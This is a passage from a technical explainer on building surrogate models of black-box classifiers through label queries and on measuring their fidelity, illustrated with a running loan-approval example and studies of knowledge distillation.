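| musk-1 (whether a molecule is a musk) | Linear support vector machine, 88% | 46% | 1% | 32% |
| chess-krvkp (chess endgames) | Neural network, 99% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

On the energy data, the boundary is curved, so a linear copy can't match it. The ranking reverses on the musk data, where the linear copy does better than the trees because the reference model is linear and has many features. Unceta and colleagues suggest that a million inputs were probably too few for the musk data, but the logistic regression used the same million and disagreed with the reference model on only 1% of cases. The number of queries needed depends on how well the copy's form suits the boundary. The trees weren't too small either, since each one grew until every leaf held a single sample, which also made them useless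 as explanations.

The chess results look more like a sampling problem, because all three copies did about equally badly. The likely reason is that the features are categories converted to numbers, so uniform sampling produces in-between values that no chess position has. The reverse happened on breast-cancer data, where a logistic regression copy disagreed with its reference model on about 32% of synthetic inputs but only 6% of real ones.

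### Sampling close to the boundary

Uniform sampling wastes many queries on easy cases. In the loan example, a query at (0.95, 0.95) will return "approve", which almost any surrogate would predict. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (Unceta, Palacios and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that places more of its queries near the boundary.

The algorithm first queries random inputs until the label changes, perhaps from "approve" at (0.9, 0.9) to "reject" at (0.1, 0.2). The boundary must pass between those two points, so the algorithm queries their midpoint, (0.5, 0.55). The label there is "approve", so there must be a crossing in the half nearer the rejected point. The algorithm keeps halving the gap until it has two points with different labels less than 0.01 apart, which takes at most eight queries in the unit square. From there, it moves in steps of 0.05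 in a random direction until the label changes, then turns back across the boundary and continues, leaving a trail of points on alternating sides. When a trail ends, the algorithm starts another from the same area or searches for a new stretch of boundary.

With a fixed number of queries, shorter steps trace the boundary in more detail but cover less of it, and may never get beyond one stretch. The algorithm also can't follow a boundary it hasn't found. If the reference model rejects a small pocket of applicants surrounded by approvals, the trails along the main boundary will probably never lead there, and the pocket will stay hidden unless a random query lands in it. This is a good reason to keep some queries random, as Unceta and colleagues do for half the sample.

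A sample concentrated at the boundary also gives a poor estimate of label fidelity, because it consists largely of the inputs a surrogate is most likely to get wrong.

In tests on six datasets, copies reached about the same quality with every sampling method, given enough samples. Boundary sampling suited linear problems better. With fewer samples, a Bayesian method that queries where the label is most uncertain gave the best results. Sampling near the boundary can therefore reduce the number of queries needed, but it doesn't improve the best quality a copy can reach.

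Local surrogates have a more basic need for samples near the boundary. The applicant at (0.6, 0.1) is 0.14 from the nearest point on the reference model's boundary, which is at about (0.72, 0.18). The reference model rejects everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, so a builder who sampled only in that circle would see a single label and have nothing to fit. In *Decision Boundary Approximation*, Vlassopoulos (2019) finds the boundary point nearest the applicant, samples both labels equally around it, and fits a logistic regression there. The regression suggests which changes would get the applicant approved, but it describes the model only at the boundary, not at the applicant's position.

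### Using distances as targets

Most research on label-only copying is about choosing better inputs to query. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) instead change what the copy learns to predict. They estimate the distance from each synthetic input to the nearest input with the other label, and make it positive for one label and negative for the other. The applicant at (0.6, 0.1), for example, gets a target of −0.14 rather than "reject". This target changes gradually across the boundary, so a network can learn it more easily than a label, which changes abruptly.

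They also raise the distance to a power, α:

$$\ell_\alpha(z) = f_O(z)\,\xi(z)^\alpha$$

The reference model's label, $f_O(z)$, is +1 or −1, and $\xi(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to the decision boundary. Setting α to 0 gives the plain labels, and setting it to 1 gives the signed distance. As α increases, small irregularities in the boundary have less effect on the copy.

The builder has to estimate these distances from labels, which takes many extra queries. The less demanding of the two proposed algorithms labels a small cloud of points and a larger cloud around it, then measures the distance from each inner point to the closest outer point with a different label. The copies predicted distances well in two dimensions, with an average error of at most 0.04, but on sonar data with 60 features the error was between 0.44 and 0.50.

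Jiménez and Pujol compared their distance-trained copies with copies trained on plain labels, using three artificial and three real datasets. With small and medium numbers of synthetic inputs, the distance-trained networks generally matched the reference model better. With a million inputs and α at 1, they made 7% to 17% fewer errors against the true outcomes but disagreed with the reference model 4% to 8% more often. Copies made with gradient boosting, which builds tree ensembles, disagreed with it 60% more often. With the best α in each case, the networks disagreed 2% to 4% less often than label-trained copies, but the gradient-boosting copies still disagreed 14% more often. These last figures are somewhat optimistic because a builder would not know the best α beforehand.

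The gain in accuracy comes from smoothing. If the reference model has overfitted its training data, its boundary contains irregular patches that a smoother copy leaves out. This may be welcome in a replacement model, but it is a fault in a surrogate meant to explain decisions, because applicants in those patches would read an explanation of a decision the reference model didn't make.

A copy trained on signed distances is still a boundary-matching surrogate, because the distances depend only on the labels. But it produces a number that someone could easily mistake for the reference model's confidence.

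### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When a surrogate disagrees with its reference model, the builder can narrow down the cause by checking whether the two also disagree on the inputs used for fitting. If they do, more queries of the same kind are unlikely to help, because either the surrogate's model class is too simple or the fitting procedure missed a better solution. If they agree on those inputs but disagree on new ones, the queries probably missed part of the boundary.

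Queries can easily miss whole regions of the input space when there are many features. A region that spans half the range of each of 20 features fills about one millionth of the space. If we sample a million queries uniformly, there is about a 39% chance that none of them lands in that region.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) compare three local methods, roughly separating the effect of sampling from that of the model class. LIME samples widely, gives nearby points more weight and fits a linear model. LEMON also fits a linear model but samples directly from the neighbourhood of the input. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples as LEMON does but fits a model made of several linear pieces. On five datasets, LEMON's error in predicting the reference model's score was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. For a random forest trained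 on wine data, with a fairly small neighbourhood, the error was 0.185 for LIME, 0.082 for LEMON and 0.030 for HF-LIME. Shrestha and colleagues tested all three methods on points drawn the way LEMON and HF-LIME draw theirs, which probably helped those two. The errors are in the score, so the percentages can't be read as gains in label fidelity.

A fitting procedure can fail even with unlimited data and a suitable model class. The usual way to grow a decision tree is to choose the best split available at each stage and never reconsider it. In the loan example, the best first split is income at 0.5. Even after the best further split of each half, the tree disagrees with the reference model on 14.6% of the square. A tree of the same size can reduce this to 8.3% by splitting on history first, at 0.5, and then requiring an income above 0.67 from applicants with weaker histories and above 0.33 from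 the rest. The usual algorithm doesn't find this tree because a first split on history, taken alone, produces twice as much disagreement as one on income.

A surrogate can also disagree with the lender's model without any fitting error. Suppose the lender raises its approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.55. A surrogate that copied the old boundary perfectly would now be wrong about every applicant scoring between those thresholds. Scores in that range cover one twelfth of the square.

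Merged classes can do more damage. If the lender refers scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to a loan officer but logs the referrals as "not approved", a surrogate fitted to the log treats referred applicants like rejected ones. Referrals cover a third of the square, and the surrogate mislabels all of them. It could still score 100% against the log, so nobody would notice the errors until they compared its labels with the lender's decisions.

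### Networks that fail to match their teachers

The most detailed evidence on imperfect fitting comes from research on knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is typically a neural network that is smaller than the teacher but still much too large for a person to interpret. These studies therefore test how well one model can copy another, but not whether people can learn anything from the copy.

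Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, gave some students the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect match was possible in principle. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities instead of just their labels. Students gave the same label as their teachers for over 99% of test images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best method of varying the training images.

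More varied data tended to improve agreement on test images, but it made the teacher harder to match on the training images. With the 50,000 synthetic images, a student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the images it had trained on. With the heaviest variation, agreement fell to 60%. A smaller network trained with only basic variations of its images agreed with its teacher on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

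To test whether the training procedure was at fault, Stanton and colleagues started some students with a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started with 25% of the blend from the teacher still matched it poorly after training, but those that started with 37.5% reached nearly 100% agreement. A matching set of weights therefore existed, and ordinary training from a random start failed to find it. Stanton and colleagues also found that the students that agreed most with their teachers were not always the most accurate.

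*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) partly revises that last finding by varying the amount of training data. The researchers trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and the other on the true labels. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, the label-trained student was 35% accurate and the distilled one about 25 percentage points better. With all the data, the advantage was only 2 points. Across datasets and data sizes, the students that gained most in accuracy from distillation also tended to gain most in agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. The benefits shrank when the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with plain labels, particularly when data were scarce. Someone fitting a boundary-matching surrogate usually has only plain labels and little data.

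In language models, the link between agreement and performance looks weaker. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the smallest students' average performance by up to about 10%. But on six mathematics tasks, the rank correlation between a student's performance and how often its answers matched the teacher's ranged from −0.09 to −0.63. This correlation was statistically significant on only two of the six, and on none of the eight commonsense tasks. They also used overlap in wording to measure how closely the students' written reasoning resembled the teacher's. On the mathematics tasks, this resemblance had a correlation with performance of between −0.25 and 0.01, which was never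 significant.

These correlations combine students of different sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of closer copying. Overlap in wording is also a crude measure of reasoning, since two models can describe the same steps in different words. The results are still clear evidence against using accuracy as a substitute for label fidelity. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of cases.

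Chance is another source of drift. A language model can give many different answers to one prompt, but the usual method trains the student on only one. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled ten small language models from GPT-2 this way and found that their answers varied less than the teacher's. Small changes to the students' starting weights also produced noticeably different students. Training on five of the teacher's answers per question instead of one raised the correlation between the students' variability and the teacher's from 0.07 to 0.14, which is still very low.

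The narrowing did not always occur. In another of their experiments, where every student had the same starting weights and the same teacher answers, the students' answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei also trained logistic regressions and small networks using only a teacher's labels for handwritten digits, and the students were about as confident on average as their teachers. So labels alone can sometimes be enough for a student of the same type to recover the teacher's general level of confidence, although similar averages can hide large differences on individual inputs.

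### Errors that build up over a sequence

A loan surrogate's mistake about one applicant doesn't affect the next, but a robot or game-playing program makes a long series of decisions, each of which helps determine the situation it faces next. If a surrogate agrees with the reference model on 99% of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of no disagreement in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

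A surrogate's errors are often not independent. One wrong decision may lead it into a situation the reference model never encounters. Its training data contain no examples of that situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a copy that errs with probability ε in the situations the original encounters can make up to *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps when it runs by itself. The chance of making a first mistake is at most *T*ε, and an early mistake can lead to errors in nearly all *T* steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this allows up to 10 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 expected from multiplying the two numbers.

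They also cite a worked case in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but later it has to use its own prediction. If the model's error rate in training is 1%, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data in the situations that the copy itself gets into:

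1. Run the reference model, record the situations it meets and its action in each, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Let the surrogate make the decisions, and record the situations that it meets.
3. Ask the reference model what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, fit a new surrogate and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the builder keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of these surrogates incurs a total penalty that exceeds the reference model's by at most about *uT*ε, plus a constant. ε is the average error of the best surrogate in the chosen class on all the situations collected, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the reference model takes over afterwards. If the reference model can recover from a wrong turn within a few steps, *u* is small and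 the bound grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². If a single mistake is irreversible, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with *T*². DAgger also can't make up for a surrogate that is too simple, because ε then stays high however much data the builder collects.

The algorithm needs only black-box access to the reference model, but it must be possible to query that model about situations it would not have reached by itself. This is easy in a simulator and harder with a log of past behaviour.

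In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to distil an agent's behaviour into a decision tree for people to learn from. A language model then turns the path that the tree follows in the current situation into a written explanation. One of their agents searches a building for victims. The researchers had programmed it to prefer exploring new rooms to clearing rubble, which meant they could check the explanations against that preference. When the agent's next move was ambiguous, an expert judged that 90% of the explanations identified its overall strategy correctly, but only 35% identified its immediate goal. Either the tree or the language model could have introduced those errors, so the figures don't measure the fidelity of the tree alone.

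## Measuring how far the surrogate departs from the reference model

An evaluator checks a surrogate by giving it and the reference model the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Comparing labels before explanations makes sense because a surrogate that reaches a different decision about an applicant can't explain the reference model's decision.

### Label fidelity on fresh inputs

Write $b(x)$ for the reference model's label for input *x*, and $w(x)$ for the surrogate's. Label fidelity on a population *P* is the probability that they match:

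$$F_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\,w(x) = b(x)\,\right]$$

The evaluator estimates how often the surrogate matches the reference model from the share of matches in a random sample of inputs. The sample must exclude the inputs used to fit the surrogate, since a deep enough tree can memorise those. The estimate doesn't require true outcomes, so a lender can test the surrogate on last week's applicants without waiting to see who repays.

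High fidelity can mean little if one label dominates. If the lender rejects 95% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everybody has 95% fidelity. One version in DFKI's catalogue computes fidelity separately for each class, which here gives 100% for rejections and 0% for approvals. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) instead compares the surrogate with a trivial predictor. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's disagreement with the reference model to the trivial predictor's. Burger uses it for scores, but it also works for labels. If rejecting everybody achieves 95% fidelity, a surrogate with 97% fidelity has a skill of 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

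Perfect agreement in a sample doesn't prove perfect agreement in the population. If the models disagree on a share ε of the population, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* random cases is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the surrogate matches the reference model on all 300 test cases, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1%, or three divided by 300. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 applicants are under 25, finding no disagreements still allows a rate of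 nearly 10% for them. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 matching cases. Most reference models can easily answer that many queries, so evaluators rarely have a good reason to stop at 300.

### The choice of test population

The loan surrogate approves anyone with an income above 0.5. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, it matches the reference model's rule (0.6 × income + 0.4 × history > 0.5) for 83.3% of them. If every applicant instead has a history between 0.4 and 0.6, the reference model's income cut-off only moves from 0.57 to 0.43 and is on average 1/30 away from the surrogate's. The models then disagree on 3.3% of applicants, and fidelity rises to 96.7%. If all the histories were below 0.2, fidelity would be 73.3%.

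The same surrogate and reference model can have different fidelity figures on different populations, and all of those figures can be correct. A fidelity figure should therefore come with a description of the population used to measure it, which should resemble the people who will read the explanations. If readers will use the surrogate to plan changes to their records, the test should also include changed records.

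Artificially generated test inputs may describe people who couldn't exist. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of American census records, and 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. When both values are zero, as they are for many people, symmetrical noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Resampling from similar real records produced no impossible ones, but it can't show what happens to unusual applicants.

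### Fidelity near the boundary

The next measurement keeps only inputs within some distance *d* of a decision boundary:

$$F_{\text{near}}(d) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\,w(x) = b(x) \mid \text{distance to boundary} \le d\,\right]$$

In the population with histories from 0.4 to 0.6, overall fidelity is 96.7%, but the models disagree on a quarter of the people whose income is within 1/15 of the surrogate's threshold. This strip is 2/15 wide and contains all the disagreements, which have an average width of 1/30. In the full square, the models disagree on 45% of the people in the same strip. A small change could alter the decision for applicants in this strip, so they have a particular interest in knowing where the boundary is.

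Burger found a similar pattern in local surrogates. The reference model was a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 inputs to which the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 random points around each, and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen input, compared with 0.0536 overall. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close. More than three-quarters were at least 0.7 away, where the surrogate fitted best, so the overall average mostly measured the fit far from the input being explained.

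An evaluator can easily measure distance from the surrogate's boundary, but this misses any part of the reference model's boundary that the surrogate lacks, such as the edge of a small region of inputs that the reference model rejects. When the reference model returns scores, the evaluator should also collect inputs whose scores are close to that model's threshold.

### Fidelity by subgroup

Overall fidelity is a weighted average. If the population divides into groups $A_1, \dots, A_K$, then

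$$F_P = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(A_k)\, F_{A_k}$$

Suppose fidelity is 98% for nine-tenths of people and 78% for the rest. The average is still high, at 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 78% = 96%, but the surrogate misstates decisions 11 times as often for people in the smaller group, who account for more than half of all the errors.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, propose two measures of this. The first is the largest shortfall of any group from the overall figure:

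$$\Delta = \max_k \left( F_P - F_{A_k} \right)$$

The second is the average difference between pairs of groups. In the example, they are 18 and 20 percentage points.

They tested explanation methods on data about income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For a neural network predicting bar exam results, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average. The shortfall was 11.5 points for a small decision tree and 13.5 for a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. When the reference model was a logistic regression, no method's shortfall exceeded 3.7 points. A neural network's boundary is harder to copy with a simple model, and the resulting errors can be larger for some groups than for others.

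The group with the lowest fidelity isn't always a minority. For LIME and a neural network on the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average. The average lies closer to the larger group's fidelity, so these figures imply that the sex with lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the people. Training the tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably close the gaps.

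A surrogate can also be equally faithful for two groups but err in opposite directions. Suppose it matches the lender's decisions for 90% of men and 90% of women, but every man it gets wrong was rejected by the lender and every woman it gets wrong was approved. It then overstates men's approval rate by 10 percentage points and understates women's by 10, so an audit that used the surrogate in place of the lender would get the difference between the sexes wrong by 20 points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate's error in the difference between two groups' approval rates equals the difference between its average signed errors for them.

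### Score divergence

If anyone will use the surrogate's scores, or attributions computed from them, the evaluator needs to compare those as well. With $p(x)$ for the reference model's probability and $q(x)$ for the surrogate's, Burger's measure is

$$D_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[(q(x) - p(x))^2\right]$$

This treats a gap between 0.50 and 0.60 as 100 times worse than one between 0.01 and 0.0001. To a lender estimating defaults, the second gap may matter more, because one model puts the risk at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which DFKI also lists, is more sensitive to such differences:

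$$\text{KL} = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It gives 0.020 for the first pair and 0.036 for the second.

Both measures are meaningful only if the surrogate's number represents the same quantity as the reference model's. A decision tree fitted to labels can give the share of approvals in each leaf, but that share describes the fitting sample and may be only weakly related to the lender's estimate of risk.

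In Burger's crescent experiment, a surrogate trained on probabilities matched them almost no better than one trained on labels. Its squared error near the chosen inputs was 0.1093, compared with 0.1094 for the one trained on labels. A logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, so its form probably limited the fit more than its training targets did.

### Small changes to the input or the procedure

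DFKI describes a stability check that measures fidelity twice, once on real inputs and once on slightly altered copies:

$$S = \left| F_P - F_{P'} \right|$$

Here *P′* is the altered population, and a small *S* is good. If every history between 0.4 and 0.6 fell by 0.1, the loan surrogate's fidelity would fall from 96.7% to 93.3%, doubling the disagreement rate. But *S* can be zero for a bad surrogate. If the models disagree on 10% of inputs before the change and on a different 10% after it, the two errors cancel. The evaluator should therefore also count how often one model's label changes while the other's stays the same.

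A surrogate's explanation may also change when the builder repeats the procedure with new random samples. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) measures this by repeating the procedure many times for the same input and comparing the selected features using the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of four features with three in common score 3/5. In its experiments, SHAP was perfectly stable on a dataset with ten features but not on datasets with more features, where the software estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations.

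Burger's census experiments show why an evaluator can't infer this kind of stability from fidelity. Burger fitted local linear surrogates to a random forest at 250 inputs. Redrawing the sample of nearby records changed the top feature 8% of the time. Shuffling feature values among those records changed it 16% to 20% of the time, yet the average squared error on real neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Linear models that weight the features differently can fit a curved surface about equally well.

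### Explanation fidelity

For attributions, DFKI gives the overlap of the two models' top features as a typical measure of explanation fidelity. If $T_k$ is the set of a model's *k* highest-ranked features for an input, the overlap is

$$O_k = \frac{\left| T_k(b) \cap T_k(w) \right|}{k}$$

If two rankings of *n* features are random, their top *k* features overlap by a fraction *k*/*n* on average. With five features, a 60% overlap in the top three is therefore no better than chance.

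The measure also ignores order within the top *k*. *Can we Agree?* (2023) accounts for order by averaging the overlap over the top one, top two and so on up to *k*. Thackshanaramana gives an example from the COMPAS records in which one model ranks prior convictions, age and charge degree highest, and the other ranks age, prior convictions and sex highest. The overlaps for the top one, two and three are 0, 1 and 2/3, so the average is 0.56, compared with 0.67 for the top three alone.

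Spearman's rank correlation covers the whole list:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature *i* and there are no ties. It counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. Thackshanaramana reports a correlation of 0.30 for the COMPAS example, but the listed weights for the six features give about 0.66. Evaluators should publish the attributions themselves so that others can check such figures.

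Rankings also leave out the size of each attribution. Averaged over the loan square, income accounts for 60% of the total size of the reference model's Shapley values and history for 40%, while income accounts for 100% in the surrogate. Both models rank income first and history second, so the rank correlation of these averages is 1, even though the surrogate ignores history. Comparing applicants one at a time reveals the problem. With the average applicant as the baseline, history has the larger Shapley value for a third of applicants under the reference model, but for none under the surrogate.

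There is some evidence that models with similar scores also have similar attributions. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares surrogates built to replace slow computer simulations. Pairs with more similar predictions also tended to have more similar SHAP values, with a correlation of around 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity. But the study compared the surrogates only with each other, because SHAP values for the simulator itself required too much computation. It therefore can't rule out that the surrogates shared the same mistakes.

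The most direct test of a counterfactual is to apply the surrogate's suggested change and check whether the reference model's label changes. For every rejected applicant, the loan surrogate's counterfactual is to raise income to just above 0.5. Among applicants whom both models reject, this works only for those with a history above 0.5, who make up 40% of the group in the full square. If histories lie between 0.4 and 0.6, label fidelity is 96.7%, but the change still fails for 52% of these applicants. These failures fall short by at most 1/15 in income, so the evaluator should report the size of each shortfall as well as the number of failures.

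Amparore and colleagues have a related measure called prescriptivity. They move the input to the nearest point $x'$ on a local surrogate's boundary and check how close the reference model's score is to the threshold there. For a threshold of 0.5, the measure is

$$1 - 2\left| p(x') - 0.5 \right|$$

In one example, a fictional patient has a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing three features, including blood pressure, brings the score to about 0.49, which gives a prescriptivity of 0.98. A final score of 0.51 would give the same prescriptivity but leave the patient classed as at risk. Prescriptivity measures how accurately the surrogate locates the boundary, so it can't replace a count of how many labels change.

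An evaluator can also test an attribution directly against the reference model's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three well-known tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity checks how well the attributions predict changes in the model's score. Sufficiency checks whether the chosen features alone keep the score high, and comprehensiveness checks whether the score falls without them.

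Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a high income or a wealthy guarantor, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only income scores perfectly on sufficiency, because income alone secures approval, but very badly on comprehensiveness, because removing income doesn't change the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of criterion must depend on the explanation's purpose. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Evaluators should choose the criterion before seeing the results, because otherwise they can too easily report whichever one favours the surrogate.

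### Describing where two models disagree

Fidelity figures show how often two models disagree, but only roughly where. Model differencing learns a readable description of the inputs where they disagree. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) do this using only the two models' outputs. The evaluator marks each input 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, then trains a set of rules to predict those marks.

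We can judge the rules by their precision, which is the share of flagged inputs on which the models disagree, and their recall, which is the share of all disagreements that the rules flag. In the loan square, the rule "income between 0.5 and 0.67 and history below 0.25", together with its mirror image on the other side of the centre, has 100% precision but only 50% recall. Widening the rule to "income between 0.5 and 0.83 and history below 0.5", and its mirror image to match, raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 50%. The wider rules are better for warning people away from a surrogate's unreliable regions.

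In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) fit a single tree to two models to show their disagreements in the context of each model's decision logic. The models share splits until one more split could perfectly separate at least one model's labels, after which each model gets its own branches. Any two overlapping leaves with different labels, one from each model, give a difference rule.

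Haldar and colleagues tested this on pairs of models from 13 datasets, with trees up to six levels deep. The shared trees needed 21 difference rules on average, compared with 337 when they fitted a separate tree to each model. Precision was about the same, but recall was 23% lower. On the census income data, 18 rules covered 88% of the disagreements between a neural network and a boosted tree ensemble, with 96% precision. On a waveform dataset, recall was only 2% for one pair of models. The evaluator therefore has to test difference rules on fresh inputs too, because a region without rules may still contain disagreements that the tree missed.

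A language model can also write the description. In *VERBA* (2025), Doda, Javaji and Zhu show a language model a sample of inputs with both models' outputs and ask it to describe the differences. A second language model then uses this description to try to predict one model's outputs from the other's. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs, overall accuracy reached 80%, but copying the other model's outputs would be right 75% to 80% of the time. Doda and colleagues also report accuracy on just the inputs where the two models disagree, where copying would score zero. For logistic regressions with the same level of disagreement, the best language model's descriptions gave 64% accuracy on those inputs.

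### Whether the surrogate keeps the network's accuracy

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asks a different question: whether a surrogate keeps the predictive advantage that a neural network has over a simpler model. Eshbaugh fits a linear surrogate *g* to a network *f* that predicts a number, and defines the network's linearity score as

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

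A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's output exactly, and 0 means it predicts that output no better than a constant would. The score is the $R^2$ statistic with the network's output in place of the true outcome.

On artificial data following the curve *x* sin *x*, the network's $R^2$ against the true values was 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a curve that no straight line fits. On medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate copied the network well. But the surrogate's $R^2$ against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

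The linear surrogate was bound to lose the network's advantage here, because no linear model can have a lower squared error on a population than the best linear fit to that population's true outcomes. A more flexible surrogate can keep some of the advantage, as TREPAN's trees did when they outperformed trees grown directly from the data.

The fall from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits and all the figures came from one population, the gap of 0.11 could only come from a linear pattern in the network's errors. Those errors make up 0.13 of the variance, so a linear correction would remove most of them and raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network seems unlikely to miss such a large and simple pattern, so details of the training or the test sample may account for much of the drop.

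Eshbaugh's third test used California house prices. The network and the surrogate learned from the middle 80% of the data by local income. Within that range, the linearity score was about 0.65, and the typical error was 0.72 for the surrogate and 0.52 for the network. In the richest tenth, the linearity score was nearly the same, but both errors rose, to 0.84 for the surrogate and 0.93 for the network. In the poorest tenth, the linearity score fell to 0.29.

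The surrogate predicted prices in the richest areas better than the network did, so its predictions there must have differed from the network's. That would be welcome if the surrogate were replacing the network, but a surrogate used to explain why the network valued a particular house as it did has to repeat the network's mistakes. Accuracy against true outcomes therefore can't substitute for any of the fidelity measures, and a high linearity score doesn't show that the network or its surrogate predicts well.

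### A short protocol

The evaluator should first decide who will read the explanations and draw test inputs from that group. No pass mark suits every use, so the evaluator should then set one for each check before running it.

1. **Label fidelity, overall and for each label.** If this fails, the surrogate is explaining decisions that the reference model didn't make. Testing it on the fitting inputs will help show whether the builder needs a different kind of model or more queries.
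2. **Fidelity near the boundary.** A surrogate that fails only here may still describe clear-cut cases, but nobody should use it to advise applicants on what would change the decision.
3. **Fidelity by subgroup.** If one group falls short, the builder should collect more queries from it or fit it a separate surrogate. Until that works, the group needs explanations from another source.
4. **Score divergence.** Failure rules out using the surrogate for rankings, new thresholds or attributions of the score. Its labels may still be sound.
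5. **Stability.** If fidelity drops after small changes to the inputs, the surrogate is unsafe for people whose records may change. If refitting changes the explanation, a single version of it is partly a product of chance.
6. **Explanation fidelity.** A surrogate that passes the earlier checks and fails this one can predict the reference model's decisions but can't supply its reasons. The evaluator should compute attributions and counterfactuals from the reference model itself, which the comparison has already required for the test inputs.

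Difference rules are useful after a failure at any of the first three steps, because they can tell readers which cases to exclude.

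## How mismatches mislead the people who read the explanation

How much a mismatch matters depends on who reads the surrogate and what they do with it. Readers turn to the surrogate only because they can't read the reference model, which means few of them can spot an error by themselves. They may not look for errors either. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people tend to trust explanations too much and rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent. The word "explanation" makes this worse because, as *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out, calling a simple approximation an explanation suggests reliable knowledge of how the complicated model works.

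The loan surrogate approves anyone with an income above 0.5, but the lender's rule is 0.6 × income + 0.4 × history > 0.5. This mismatch can mislead people in several ways.

### Reasons for decisions that the reference model did not make

The lender rejects an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a history of 0.1, but the surrogate approves them. Staff who consult the surrogate to explain this rejection will find only a reason for approval. They can easily catch the mistake because they can see the real decision.

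People who read the surrogate before a decision is made have no such check. Suppose the lender publishes the income rule as a guide for customers. Someone with an income of 0.4 and a history of 0.9 reads it and doesn't apply, although the lender would have approved them. The lender never hears from this person, so nobody learns of the mistake.

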